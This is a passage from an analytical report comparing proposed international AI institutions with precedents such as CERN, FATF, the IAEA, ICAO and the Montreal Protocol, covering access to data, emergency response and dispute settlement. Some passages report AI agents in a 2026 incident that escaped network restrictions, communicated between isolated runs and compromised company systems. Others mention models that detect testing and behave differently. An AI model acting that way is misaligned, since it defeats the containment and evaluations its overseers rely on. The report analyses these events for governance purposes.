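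The Project is a poor example of precedent bias on membership or openness, because Ho and colleagues saw that CERN's rules in these areas would not suit AI and replaced them. But their description leaves out CERN's ban on military work and offers no replacement. That may matter, because a method that makes a model more reliable could also make it more useful to an army.

Other proposals borrow even less from CERN. As examples of similar proposals, Ho and colleagues cite an interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and an article by Samuel Hammond that called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. CERN and the Manhattan Project had opposite rules on secrecy and military work. If the same kind of proposal can be compared to both, people are probably drawn to the size of the effort and the concentration of talent. Miotti's consortium, which would run the world's only advanced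 AI facility, departs furthest from CERN, since a monopoly meant to keep dangerous systems out of other hands could hardly publish its methods.

In Europe the phrase "CERN for AI" has become a loose label for public spending on AI research and computing. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised in 2024 to set up a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. In November 2025 the Commission launched the pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute that brings together computing power, data and funding for scientists. It has also compared its planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI, to CERN. In January 2026 EU governments changed the rules of their joint supercomputing programme so that it could support the gigafactories. The gigafactories are public-private partnerships and RAISE has no central laboratory, so neither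 plan follows CERN's model of a single institution that governments own and run under a treaty.

### Studying something that companies own

The three claims in the charge leave out that neither the IPCC nor CERN had to obtain what it studies from competing private companies. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and CERN makes its own particle collisions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues come closest to identifying this difference when they object that restricted data hampers digital research.

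The problem is severe for AI. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for this point, so the two reports should not count as separate findings.

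Better access would not solve every measurement problem. The Panel also warns that a model may have memorised the answers to a published test, and that models may recognise when they are being tested and perform differently. Climate scientists do not face this second problem, because observing a glacier does not change how fast it melts. Checking for hidden behaviour may require measuring a model's internals, which outsiders can do on a closed model only if its developer gives them access.

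*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the Hugging Face incident, shows this dependence in practice. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The brief drew on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. The incident was harder to keep quiet because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If the agents had compromised only OpenAI's systems, the Panel might never have heard about it.

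Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical fault in the model, and gave too little weight to legal liability. They also object that the Panel read the agents' written messages as evidence of motives, as if people had written them. The criticism of emphasis seems fair, though the Panel did not ignore the company's part. When the United Nations announced the brief, it called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but treated the agents' adoption of their own goals as the graver concern. A panel that relies on companies' disclosures may find it easier to describe what a model did than to establish what managers knew, because companies can hand over logs of a model's behaviour more easily than internal discussions of risk.

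Several remedies are possible, but each is partial. Researchers can download and study open-weight models, and Ho and colleagues think some work on the inner workings of models does not need the newest ones. However, a panel that wants to warn governments about new dangers needs to know about the newest models. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which should produce some evidence not chosen by companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wanted their proposed panel to have enough leverage to persuade companies to share important data. The General Assembly gave the UN Panel no right to demand data but encouraged companies to support it with voluntary contributions, so a developer could help pay for the Panel without giving it any information.

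A shared laboratory could avoid the problem by training its own models, as CERN makes its own collisions, but it would then have to keep up with the companies. In 2023, Ho and colleagues illustrated the cost by citing a report on Anthropic's four-year, $5 billion plan to compete with OpenAI. CERN spends roughly that much in four years, and leading developers now spend far more. If a public laboratory did keep up, it would also become another developer of the systems it was meant to make safe.

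Staffing the Project would also be difficult. Particle physicists who want to use the largest collider have to work with CERN, but AI safety researchers may do their best work inside the companies that build the leading models. Ho and colleagues worry that the Project would draw researchers away from where they are most useful, and suggest that some could hold posts at both the Project and a company.

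Ho and colleagues recognise the problem of access for the Safety Project but not for the Commission on Frontier AI. They list model access as a key challenge for the Project and propose ways to protect companies' secrets, so it is at least a known difficulty there. For the Commission, they discuss politicisation, the difficulty of prediction and the shortage of research, but not the possibility that companies might withhold evidence. This is a blind spot, because the Commission would need that evidence to assess advanced AI. Access is a known difficulty in Maas and Villalobos's review, which reports Bak-Coleman and colleagues' objection.

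This is better evidence of precedent bias than anything about the IPCC's speed or its government members, because an author thinking of climate science could easily assume that the data would be available. Another possible explanation is that Ho and colleagues, who wanted the Commission to recruit experts at the cutting edge of AI development, expected these experts to bring the necessary knowledge with them. Many of them work for the companies, though, and their contracts may not let them share what they know.

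## FATF: a club of governments that regulates through private firms

Banks hold most evidence of money laundering, much as developers hold most evidence about advanced AI. FATF agrees standards with governments, which then pass laws requiring private firms to check their customers and report suspicious payments. It has no companies among its members and does not inspect banks.

Both typologies cite FATF, but the charge of precedent bias fits it poorly. FATF deals with payments, which nobody can weigh or seal, and it has revised its rules for a new technology. Only the part of the charge about state-only membership clearly fits.

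### Standards without a treaty

FATF operates under a mandate from ministers, which no parliament has to ratify. *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012-2020* (2015), a legal commentary on an earlier mandate, notes that FATF has no binding founding instrument and that its acts are "mere recommendations". In FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the members agree to work together "in the form of a task force". FATF began as a temporary forum, and ministers made its mandate open-ended only from 2020.

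The system works roughly as follows:

1. The Plenary, where all members sit, adopts standards called Recommendations. It decides by consensus and meets at least three times a year.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises the firms that the law covers.
3. Experts from other countries evaluate the result and FATF publishes their report. They check whether the laws exist and also whether they work. In the current round, as FATF (2026) explains, each country also gets a list of actions to complete within three years.
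4. The Plenary puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to a plan for fixing the problems. Those on the "black list" (Iran, North Korea and Myanmar) face a call for other countries to protect themselves.
5. Governments and banks elsewhere take the lists into account.

When FATF grey-lists a country, it only encourages other governments to consider its findings when they analyse risk. It does not call for extra checks on listed countries, and it does not want banks to cut off whole classes of customers (FATF 2025). But governments pass the message on to banks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on listed countries when reviewing their own policies.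 A bank that has to justify its foreign business to a regulator then has a reason to ask for more documents, charge more or turn customers away. The market pressure comes from many such decisions, and FATF has little control over how far banks go.

Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list in October 2026, when FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). It is hard to tell how much of these countries' reforms is due to market pressure. Ho and colleagues observe that many states adopt FATF's standards, even without being full members, because they think the standards serve their interests.

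Market pressure is probably weakest on the largest economies. Charles Pycraft, who writes about offshore finance, reports that FATF's latest evaluation of the United States rated it low on the transparency of company ownership and placed it in enhanced follow-up (Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*). Enhanced follow-up requires a country to report back to FATF more often, and is much milder than grey-listing. Even if FATF grey-listed the United States, few banks could stop dealing in dollars. An AI body that relied on market pressure would have the same difficulty with the United States and China, the two countries whose cooperation it would need most.

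### A small club with a large network

FATF's website lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Hong Kong, which is listed separately from China, and Russia, whose membership FATF suspended in February 2023. According to Digital Watch's *Financial Action Task Force*, two regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council, are also members, bringing the total to 40.

Nine regional bodies extend FATF's network to 205 jurisdictions. Of these, 167 have no seat of their own in the Plenary that sets the standards they apply. Their regional bodies can attend and help develop the standards, but do not take part in the final decision. A guest scheme also let Jamaica and Nigeria attend the June 2026 Plenary as individual countries.

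Ho and colleagues warned that a small club may find it hard to enlist other countries later. FATF has enlisted nearly every country, at least formally, but it could do so partly because banks everywhere want to deal with banks in its members' markets. An AI club would need to offer something outsiders wanted as much, such as access to chips or the best models.

### How FATF extended its rules to crypto-assets

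FATF's treatment of crypto-assets, which it calls virtual assets, shows how it applies its method to a new technology. In October 2018, FATF amended Recommendation 15 to cover crypto-assets and the businesses that trade or hold them for customers, and in June 2019 it adopted detailed requirements. Countries must assess the risks, license or register crypto businesses, and supervise them. They may also ban these businesses, provided they enforce the ban.

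FATF finished the detailed rules only eight months after it amended Recommendation 15, while a typical ICAO standard takes about two years. But the eight months don't include the time FATF took to decide that it needed new rules, and Bitcoin was almost ten years old by the time of the amendment.

Countries have been much slower to apply the rules. FATF (2026) reports how well their laws and institutions met Recommendation 15 in published evaluations:

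| Year | Jurisdictions assessed | Compliant or largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 12 (23%) | 33 | 8 |
| 2023 | 98 | 25 (26%) | 50 | 23 |
| 2024 | 130 | 33 (25%) | 65 | 32 |
| 2025 | 138 | 41 (30%) | 68 | 29 |
| 2026 | 149 | 52 (35%) | 64 | 33 |

By April 2026, almost seven years after FATF finished the detailed rules, about a third of the assessed jurisdictions were compliant or largely compliant, and only one was fully compliant. More jurisdictions were assessed each year, so the table doesn't track a fixed set, but progress has been slow.

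The figures for the "Travel Rule" show a similar lag between passing a law and using it. This rule requires a crypto business to collect information about the sender and recipient of a transfer and pass it on immediately. In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83 per cent) had passed the necessary legislation, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. Measured against the whole network of 205, that is 44 per cent, although some of the others have banned crypto businesses and do not need the rule. Roughly half of the 91 had yet to take any action to enforce it. (FATF's summary puts the share at "almost half", while its main text gives 55 of 91.)

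Governments also rate themselves more favorably than their peers do. In the same survey, 124 of 145 jurisdictions said they had assessed the risks of crypto-assets. Evaluators found that only 48 of 149 had met or mostly met the requirement on risk. The figures measure slightly different things, because the requirement also covers acting on the assessment. Even so, the gap is a good reason for an AI body to evaluate countries instead of relying on what they report.

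The main worry with ICAO was how long it takes to write a rule. FATF can write one fairly quickly because it needs no treaty and only 40 members have to agree. In the crypto case, the delay comes afterwards, when each country has to pass a law, find the businesses it covers and train people to supervise them. FATF finds that countries with less capacity struggle most.

This delay might matter less for AI, because few countries have companies at the frontier. Crypto business is concentrated too. FATF (2026) estimates that the jurisdictions with significant crypto activity make up about 97 per cent of the world market, and is focusing on them. But crypto businesses can serve customers from abroad, and 39 of 114 jurisdictions now require some foreign crypto businesses to get a licence. AI companies can also sell across borders, so weak rules in a few countries could undermine the rules elsewhere.

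### The assumption that FATF does carry

FATF's method depends on having a firm to regulate. The Travel Rule adapts an older requirement for bank transfers, which normally have a financial institution at each end. But people can also send crypto-assets directly to each other from software they control, with no business involved.

Decentralised finance takes this further by letting people trade or lend through programs on a blockchain, without a conventional intermediary. FATF applies its standards to these arrangements when somebody controls them, even if that person is hard to identify. It accepts that the standards cannot readily apply to truly decentralised arrangements and recommends other measures against the risks. In the 2026 survey, 44 of 142 jurisdictions said their measures covered decentralised finance, but only four required a licence or registration and only two had granted one.

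FATF's own work shows something close to precedent bias. FATF applied a rule designed for banks to a technology that does not always need banks. It knows about this gap, so the gap is a known difficulty in the terms used for the typologies.

An AI body modelled on FATF would face the same gap with open-weight models. A government can regulate the company that trains a model, and it can require cloud providers to check who rents their chips, much as banks check their customers. But once somebody has downloaded the model and runs it on their own machines, they can use it without going through a firm. The assumption that users must go through a firm is not part of any of the three claims in the charge, yet it is the one that a designer copying FATF is most likely to inherit.

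### Testing the state-only claim

The table compares the formal roles in all five bodies.

| Body | Members | Who decides | Who takes part without a vote | Who is inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 178 states | Member states, mainly through a 35-state Board | Observers | Nuclear facilities, public or private, under agreements with governments |
| ICAO | 193 states | A Council of 36 states adopts standards | Technical experts and industry groups | National aviation regulators |
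| IPCC | Governments | Governments, by consensus | Scientists who write the reports, reviewers and observer organisations | Nobody |
| CERN | States | A Council of member states | Associate members, observers and scientific advisers | Nobody |
| FATF | 38 jurisdictions and two regional organisations | All members, by consensus | Regional bodies, the IMF, the World Bank and intergovernmental observers | Governments, which supervise private firms |

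The claim holds up well if it is about votes, because no company or charity can vote in any of the five. FATF's two regional organisations are hardly exceptions, since both represent governments.

FATF also excludes private firms even as observers, although it is the body that relies most on them to carry out its rules. Under a policy that its Plenary approved in October 2025, observers must be intergovernmental and must not "work according to private sector mechanisms" (FATF 2025). The observer it admitted in June 2026, the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, is a network of central banks and financial regulators from 83 developing economies.

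Firms have no seat in FATF, but they can supply it with specialist knowledge. FATF holds an annual forum with the private sector and civil society, and it consults publicly on some of its guidance. FATF (2025) thanked Chainalysis, Lukka, Merkle Science and TRM Labs, which analyse blockchain transactions, for contributing to its 2025 update on crypto-assets.

Having no seat can be a bigger handicap for people who object to the rules. FATF recently created a procedure for raising problems with how countries apply its standards to non-profit organisations. According to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary impacting civil society* (2025), a case against a FATF member needs the backing of one FATF member and a second backer, which can be another member, a member of a regional body, the IMF or the World Bank. A charity that has lost its bank account cannot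 start a case by itself. The coalition welcomed the procedure but was disappointed that no independent voice could use it.

### What the typologies offer companies

The four-model typology is less restricted to states than its precedents. Ho and colleagues say the institutions they describe could include private companies, academics and non-governmental organisations as well as governments. The Commission on Frontier AI would be intergovernmental, but the Advanced AI Governance Organization could be "intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder" and might work with industry groups to monitor compliance. The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a public-private partnership like Gavi and the Global Fund, and the AI Safety Project would include company experts.

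The Governance Organization is the most informative of these, because companies have no votes in its main precedents. Ho and colleagues still offer a multi-stakeholder version, which they would not have done if they had simply copied the membership of those bodies. This is only weak evidence against precedent bias, because they do not say who would sit on the board or what its members could vote on. "Multi-stakeholder" could mean an annual forum like FATF's or a veto for each leading developer. Ho and colleagues recognize that the role of companies is a difficulty, since they concede that it is unclear which procedures would be legitimate and effective and would also persuade important groups to take part.

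In the Collaborative, companies appear mainly as suppliers, whereas Gavi itself has vaccine manufacturers on its board. But companies would have considerable power in both the Collaborative and the Safety Project even without votes, because a developer that can refuse to supply its model can stop a project even if every government on the board supports it.

The seven-model review is closer to state-only, largely because of how it defines its subject. Maas and Villalobos, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, use "international institution" to cover formal intergovernmental organisations, treaty bodies and informal groups of states such as the G7, all of which consist of governments. In their introduction, they ask whether a new AI institution should decide by consensus or simple majority, but not whether anyone except states should vote. They do report other people's interest in different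 arrangements, including Turner's suggestion that ICANN, which gives non-governmental groups a formal role, could be a model for AI. The review therefore acknowledges company participation but offers little help to a reader looking for a design that includes it.

### Whether companies should have seats

The first argument for giving companies seats is their knowledge of AI. In its collection on global governance, Microsoft argues that industry's contributions matter because the private sector is pioneering the technology. It proposes three layers: industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance. Microsoft has an obvious interest in this arrangement, but its point about knowledge is hard to dispute. A committee of diplomats could easily write a testing rule that no developer could carry out, or that every developer would already pass.

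Microsoft does not ask for votes in an international body, and it might not need them, because under its scheme both domestic regulation and international governance would build on standards that industry had helped write. Whoever first defines a "dangerous capability" or an "adequate test" may have more influence than someone with one vote on the finished text. Keeping companies off the board would not prevent this kind of influence.

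Giving companies seats might also improve compliance. A company that helped write a rule finds it harder to call the rule unworkable later, much as governments find it awkward to reject an IPCC summary they have approved. This would be most useful while few countries have AI laws and an agreement depends on companies' goodwill, and less useful once the rules are law. Banks have never voted on the rules based on FATF's standards, but they follow them because their regulators can fine them or take away their licences.

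The main objection is that companies might capture the institution, using their seats to weaken the rules or to write rules that only their smaller competitors would struggle to meet. How serious this risk is depends on the voting procedure. FATF decides by consensus, so a single company with a full seat could block any standard. ICAO's Council needs two-thirds of its 36 members to adopt a standard, so blocking one takes 13 members. Four companies with seats on a similar council could not block a standard alone, but they could vote with governments that wanted to protect their own AI industries.

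Someone would also have to choose the companies. States rarely appear or disappear, but the leading AI developers may change within a few years, and a company with a seat would have little reason to give it up to a rival. A single seat for the industry would avoid this problem, but the companies would then have to agree on a representative. Civil society groups would reasonably ask for seats too, since they speak for people the rules are meant to protect.

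States, unlike companies, can also make law that binds everyone in their territory. A company can promise to test its own models, but it cannot oblige a competitor to do the same. FATF shows that an international standard need not itself be binding, but it binds firms only when a national legislature adopts it. This power to legislate is a good reason to give governments the final say over standards and penalties, but not to exclude companies from technical committees or from a partnership that distributes their products.

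The answer should therefore depend on what the institution does. A body like the Collaborative needs companies to contribute models and money, so it could be fair to give them a minority of board seats in return for firm commitments. A standard-setter needs their information more than their votes, and FATF's method offers a way to get it. FATF's standards require countries to make banks report suspicious transactions to a national authority. An AI body could similarly require its members to make developers report serious incidents and safety test results. These reports would also give a scientific panel some of the evidence it now has to ask companies for.

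## Which omissions the precedents can explain

A rule like FATF's would bring reports of AI incidents to a national authority, but it would not oblige that authority to warn other countries. Ho and colleagues' four-model typology has no arrangement for international warnings either. Copying the precedents does not explain this omission, because one of them, the IAEA, has had such an arrangement since 1986.

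The same check works for other gaps. If a precedent performs a function that the typology omits, the omission cannot be due to the precedent lacking that function. The table applies this check to four matters that Ho and colleagues cover thinly or not at all. Another critic might choose a different four, so the reasons behind each result matter more than the tally.

| Matter | Grade in the four-model typology | What its main precedents had |
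|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Blind spot | IAEA conventions on accident warnings and assistance |
| Dispute settlement | Blind spot | Rulings by ICAO's Council; arbitration and court cases under IAEA rules |
| Protection of sensitive information | Known difficulty, partly built in | IAEA confidentiality rules |
| AI agents that act on their own | Blind spot | Nothing comparable |

### Emergency response

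Ho and colleagues mention responding to accidents mainly in two footnotes. One lists monitoring after release as a precaution for responsible AI development and deployment, and the other lists accident response as a subject the AI Safety Project could research. They also suggest that the Frontier AI Collaborative could use its own systems to detect failures in other people's. But none of the four bodies would have to warn governments about an accident or organise help. This is a blind spot because Ho and colleagues give accidents with cross-border effects as a reason for international governance.

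The IAEA gained this function after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* works as follows:

1. It applies when radioactive material escapes, or probably will, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. Private facilities count as well as public ones.
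2. The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where.
3. It must then send details, such as the cause, the size of the release and the measures it is taking to protect people, and keep them up to date.
4. The IAEA immediately passes the warning to its members and gives the details to any of them that ask.

Every government that joins must name a contact point that is available at all times, and so must the IAEA.

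Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a country can ask others for experts or equipment, directly or through the IAEA. Those countries must answer promptly but can refuse. The country that asked directs the work on its own territory. Unless it has opted out, it also promises not to sue its helpers for damage, except where someone causes it deliberately. AI companies would probably want a similar promise before they lent engineers to repair another country's power grid.

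Governments can write such rules quickly after a disaster. The notification convention took effect a month after its adoption because it needed the consent of only three states. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 136 parties to it and 131 to the assistance convention.

An AI version would be harder to operate. Neighbouring countries can detect radiation from an accident themselves, whereas most evidence of an AI incident is in a company's logs. Governments would first have to make companies report to them. They would also need a narrower trigger than "could cross a border", since almost any failure of a popular online service would meet that test.

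The World Health Organization's procedure depends less on the government concerned. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO can also ask the government to verify reports from other sources. Its director-general, advised by a committee of experts, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" even if that government objects. The recommendations that follow are not binding and lapse after three months unless the WHO renews them. An AI body with similar powers could act on a warning from an independent tester or the victim of an attack. But it would need staff who could judge the evidence within hours or days, and a false alarm might lead countries to switch off systems that hospitals or banks relied on.

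Maas and Villalobos's review for the Institute for Law & AI does include stabilisation and emergency response, as one of its seven models. It lists the WHO's declarations and the 1986 notification convention as promising examples that writers on AI had not yet used. It also reports Chesterman's proposal for an AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would give early notice of emergencies and trace who was responsible for "rogue" AI. Chesterman therefore drew from the IAEA a function that Ho and colleagues left out, although they used the same precedent.

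Considering a wider range of precedents closed this gap, at least in theory. Maas and Villalobos still doubt that countries could coordinate fast enough to stop an AI system already in use that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### Dispute settlement

Ho and colleagues do not say how governments would settle disagreements about the rules. Their Advanced AI Governance Organization would need a way to do this. They suggest that countries might block AI imports from states it had not certified, and a state that lost its certification would want to contest the decision.

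Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, if two governments cannot settle a disagreement about the convention by negotiation, either can ask the ICAO Council to decide it. Council members that are parties to the dispute cannot vote on it. The loser can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to what is now the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Once a decision is final, members must close their airspace to any airline that defies it, and the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of any government that does not comply.

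This procedure looks powerful, but *The Legal Concerns of the Settlement Disputes by the Council* notes that governments have brought few cases in 80 years and concludes that they do not welcome it. The best-known case concerns Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Australia and the Netherlands filed a claim against Russia in March 2022. ICAO announced that the Council had found their claims "well founded in fact and in law". This was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between governments. The American Society of International Law dates the decision to 30 June 2025, more than three years after the claim.

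Russia then appealed to the ICJ "on all grounds", AP (2025) reported. Russia was still pursuing the case in November 2026, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026). An appeal suspends a decision of this kind, so Russia can avoid the convention's penalties until the case ends.

Article 86 has an exception that would be more useful for AI. A Council decision on whether an airline is complying with the convention normally stays in force during an appeal. An AI treaty could do the same for a ruling against a dangerous model, so that its developer could not keep selling it abroad for years while appealing.

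The IAEA also has ways to settle disputes. Article XVII of its Statute sends disagreements about the Statute to the ICJ if negotiation fails, unless the parties agree on another method. The model safeguards agreement, published online by the Federation of American Scientists, provides for three arbitrators whose decisions bind both sides. To keep disputes from delaying inspections, the agreement lets the IAEA's Board demand urgent action while a dispute is under way, and it bars governments from asking the arbitrators to overturn a finding that the agency cannot rule out diversion.

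Of the Governance Organization's three main precedents, only FATF makes no provision for a court, and it hardly needs one because its standards are not legally binding. The omission might therefore make sense for a loose group of governments, but less so for an organisation whose certificates determine who can trade. In either case, Ho and colleagues could have found a model in ICAO or the IAEA.

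Maas and Villalobos cover dispute resolution a little better. They say scholars should explore ways to resolve conflicts between the parties to an AI treaty. They also report Gutierrez's proposal for an arbitration board, which would also be open to developers. An airline, by contrast, cannot bring a case under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention.

### Protection of sensitive information

Inspectors may learn things that governments and companies want to keep secret. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem for the Governance Organization and think security procedures and automated monitoring could partly reassure governments. For the Safety Project, they go further and suggest restricting what each researcher can see.

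The IAEA had dealt with the same problem in several ways:

- Under Article VII of the Statute, its staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work.
- The model safeguards agreement lets the agency collect only the minimum information it needs, and share details only with its Board and with staff whose work requires them.
- The agency can publish a summary of the nuclear material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and the countries directly concerned agree.
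- A government can insist that inspectors study especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so that the documents never leave the country.

The last of these would suit AI well, because inspectors could examine a model on the developer's own computers. But the IAEA's rules mostly rely on officials keeping what they learn confidential. That is reasonable at a nuclear site, where the main danger is plutonium, and an inspector who leaks the floor plan has not leaked the plutonium. An AI model is itself information, and someone who copies its weights has everything needed to run it. An AI inspectorate would therefore need technical barriers to copying as well as a duty of confidentiality.

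The claim about countable materials also applies to the IAEA's confidentiality rules, because they are based on the assumption that secrets and dangerous materials are separate things. Ho and colleagues improved on this precedent by avoiding that assumption. They discuss the theft of model weights and propose controls on access.

A body that handled both inspections and emergency response would face conflicting rules on secrecy. The model safeguards agreement keeps information confidential unless a rule permits its release. The notification convention lets recipients use information freely unless the government that sent it asked for confidentiality. An AI agency could follow both rules by keeping inspection files confidential and accident reports open, but it would have to decide in advance what to do when an inspector discovered an accident.

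### AI agents that act on their own

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Ho and colleagues do not discuss agents. They mention misaligned systems and the difficulty of making AI behave as intended in new situations, but mainly as subjects for safety research. None of their four bodies would keep track of agents, decide who is responsible for them or help to shut one down.

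This is the only one of the four omissions that the precedents might explain. Uranium, aircraft and bank transfers can all cause harm, but none can form a plan. The precedents also assume that whoever is responsible for an activity knows what is going on. Safeguards, for example, begin with a government's declaration of its nuclear material, and even a government that lies usually knows what it has. A developer might honestly declare that its agents were working in isolation and be wrong, as OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face.

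The paper's date is a simpler explanation for its omission of agents. Ho and colleagues were writing in mid-2023, when agents were mostly experiments. Programs such as AutoGPT, which let a language model set itself a series of tasks, attracted a lot of attention that spring but often got stuck or repeated themselves. An author with no precedents in mind might also have left agents out.

However, Scharre, Horowitz, Kahn and others had already proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, according to Maas and Villalobos. It would reduce the risk that an autonomous military machine starts a conflict by accident, and make it clearer whether a human had intended what the machine did. Its precedents include maritime prize law and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their ships and aircraft should behave near one another. Under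 prize law, governments licensed private ships to capture enemy vessels, and courts decided afterwards whether each capture was lawful.

Prize law is quite a good precedent for AI agents, because it dealt with captains who acted for months beyond their government's reach. The licence-holder had to answer to a court, which could examine each capture without having supervised the voyage. But a captain was a person with property to lose. To influence an AI agent, a court would have to penalise its developer or user, and it might not be able to identify either if the agent had been copied onto rented servers in several countries.

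Precedents existed for part of the problem, though not among the five usual ones. Ho and colleagues probably gave agents no institution of their own because of when they wrote. Their choice of precedents may also have contributed, since nothing in the IAEA or ICAO would have suggested one. A typology written in 2026 with the same gap would be much stronger evidence of precedent bias.

### Copying a reputation

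The omission of emergency response and dispute settlement seems to count against the charge of precedent bias, since the precedents had both. A critic could reply that people copy what an institution is known for rather than what is in its statute, and the IAEA is known for its inspectors, not its accident hotline or arbitration clause.

Some evidence supports this. Ho and colleagues cite an article about the IAEA's fuel bank and a memorandum by FATF's secretariat, but not the IAEA's Statute or the Chicago Convention. The IAEA's accident conventions are separate treaties, adopted almost thirty years after the agency was founded, so even a careful reader of the Statute would not find the duty to give notice of an accident.

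The reply also makes the charge harder to test, because any omission would then confirm it. If a precedent lacked a function, the critic can blame the precedent, and if it had the function, the critic can blame the author's memory. To avoid this, the critic has to make predictions that could fail, for example that authors will omit the obscure parts of an institution and keep the famous ones, and that people who study the institution more closely will omit less. Emergency response fits both predictions. Confidentiality fits neither, since few people know the IAEA for its secrecy rules and Ho and colleagues still dealt with the problem.

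The omission of dispute settlement is hard to interpret. Most treaties have a clause on it, and negotiators can add one late without changing the rest of the design, so someone sketching four institutions in a short paper might reasonably leave it out, regardless of what they knew about ICAO.

The remedy also depends on which version of the charge is right. Designers have to look elsewhere if the usual precedents really lack something, but should reread the treaties if they have only remembered them badly.

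### ICANN: governments as advisers

If the usual precedents narrowed the typologies, other precedents should suggest designs that the typologies lack. ICANN is a useful comparison for the claim about state-only membership. It is a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. Maas and Villalobos report that Gutierrez and colleagues count it among the more successful cases of soft law (rules without the force of a treaty).

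ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee picks half of them, and most of the others come from groups that represent domain-name businesses, network operators and internet users. Governments sit on an advisory committee, which has a non-voting representative on the board. The board can reject advice that no government formally opposes only if 60 per cent of its directors vote to do so, and it must first look for a compromise. Governments also share some powers to hold the board to account, but their role is mainly advisory.

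For example, Amazon applied to ICANN for the web ending ".amazon". Brazil and Peru objected, ICANN's committee of governments advised against it in 2013, and the board rejected the application. Amazon took the case to an independent panel, which found that the board had deferred to the governments without judging the application for itself, and ICANN eventually granted the name. Under ICAO's rules, a company in Amazon's position could not have brought such a case.

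ICANN enforces its policies through contracts. A company that wants to run a top-level domain such as .com has to sign a contract committing it to policies that ICANN adopts later under an agreed procedure, and no parliament has to approve those policies. An AI body that worked the same way could let developers, cloud providers, researchers and users vote on safety tests. Cloud providers would then agree to rent large amounts of computing power only to developers who had signed a contract to run the tests.

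This would give companies a real vote, but it would also assume that they have a reason to share a system. ICANN's contracts are effective because everyone benefits from a single list of names, without which the same address could lead to different websites. AI developers have no comparable reason, and a developer with its own data centres could refuse to sign. Private governance can also be slow. ICANN's community began work on a policy for new web address endings in 2005, and companies could not apply for them until 2012.

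### The Montreal Protocol: limits that governments can adjust

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It avoids some of the slowness of treaties by letting governments tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without ratifying anything new. They try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

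Governments used this power early. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

An AI treaty could put its limit on training operations in an adjustable list of this kind. Members must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that decides on it, and the whole process takes about a year, compared with about two years and four months for an ICAO standard. If better training methods cut the operations needed for a given ability fourfold every two years, a limit that was right when proposed would be twice as high as it should be by the time it took effect under the Montreal procedure, and about five times as high under ICAO's.

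The Protocol's other useful feature is a timetable of cuts. Assuming the same rate of progress, governments could agree at the start that a limit of 10^26 operations would fall to 5 × 10^25 after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after two, unless they voted to stop the cuts. If progress in training methods slowed, this timetable would catch harmless models, but governments could vote to correct that.

The Montreal Protocol depends on counting even more directly than the IAEA does. It limits each country to a number of tonnes, weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone. Training runs can also be counted, but there is no agreed way to weight them by how dangerous they are. The Protocol also relied on substitutes that chemical companies could sell in place of CFCs, whereas a developer that cannot train its next model may have nothing equivalent to sell.

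Ho and colleagues knew this treaty, since its Scientific Assessment Panel is one of the precedents for their Commission on Frontier AI. But their suggestions for speeding up the Governance Organization do not include adjustments. They seem to have used the Protocol only as an example of scientific advice. They failed to use the precedent fully, which is nearly the opposite of copying too much.

### Gavi: seats for suppliers

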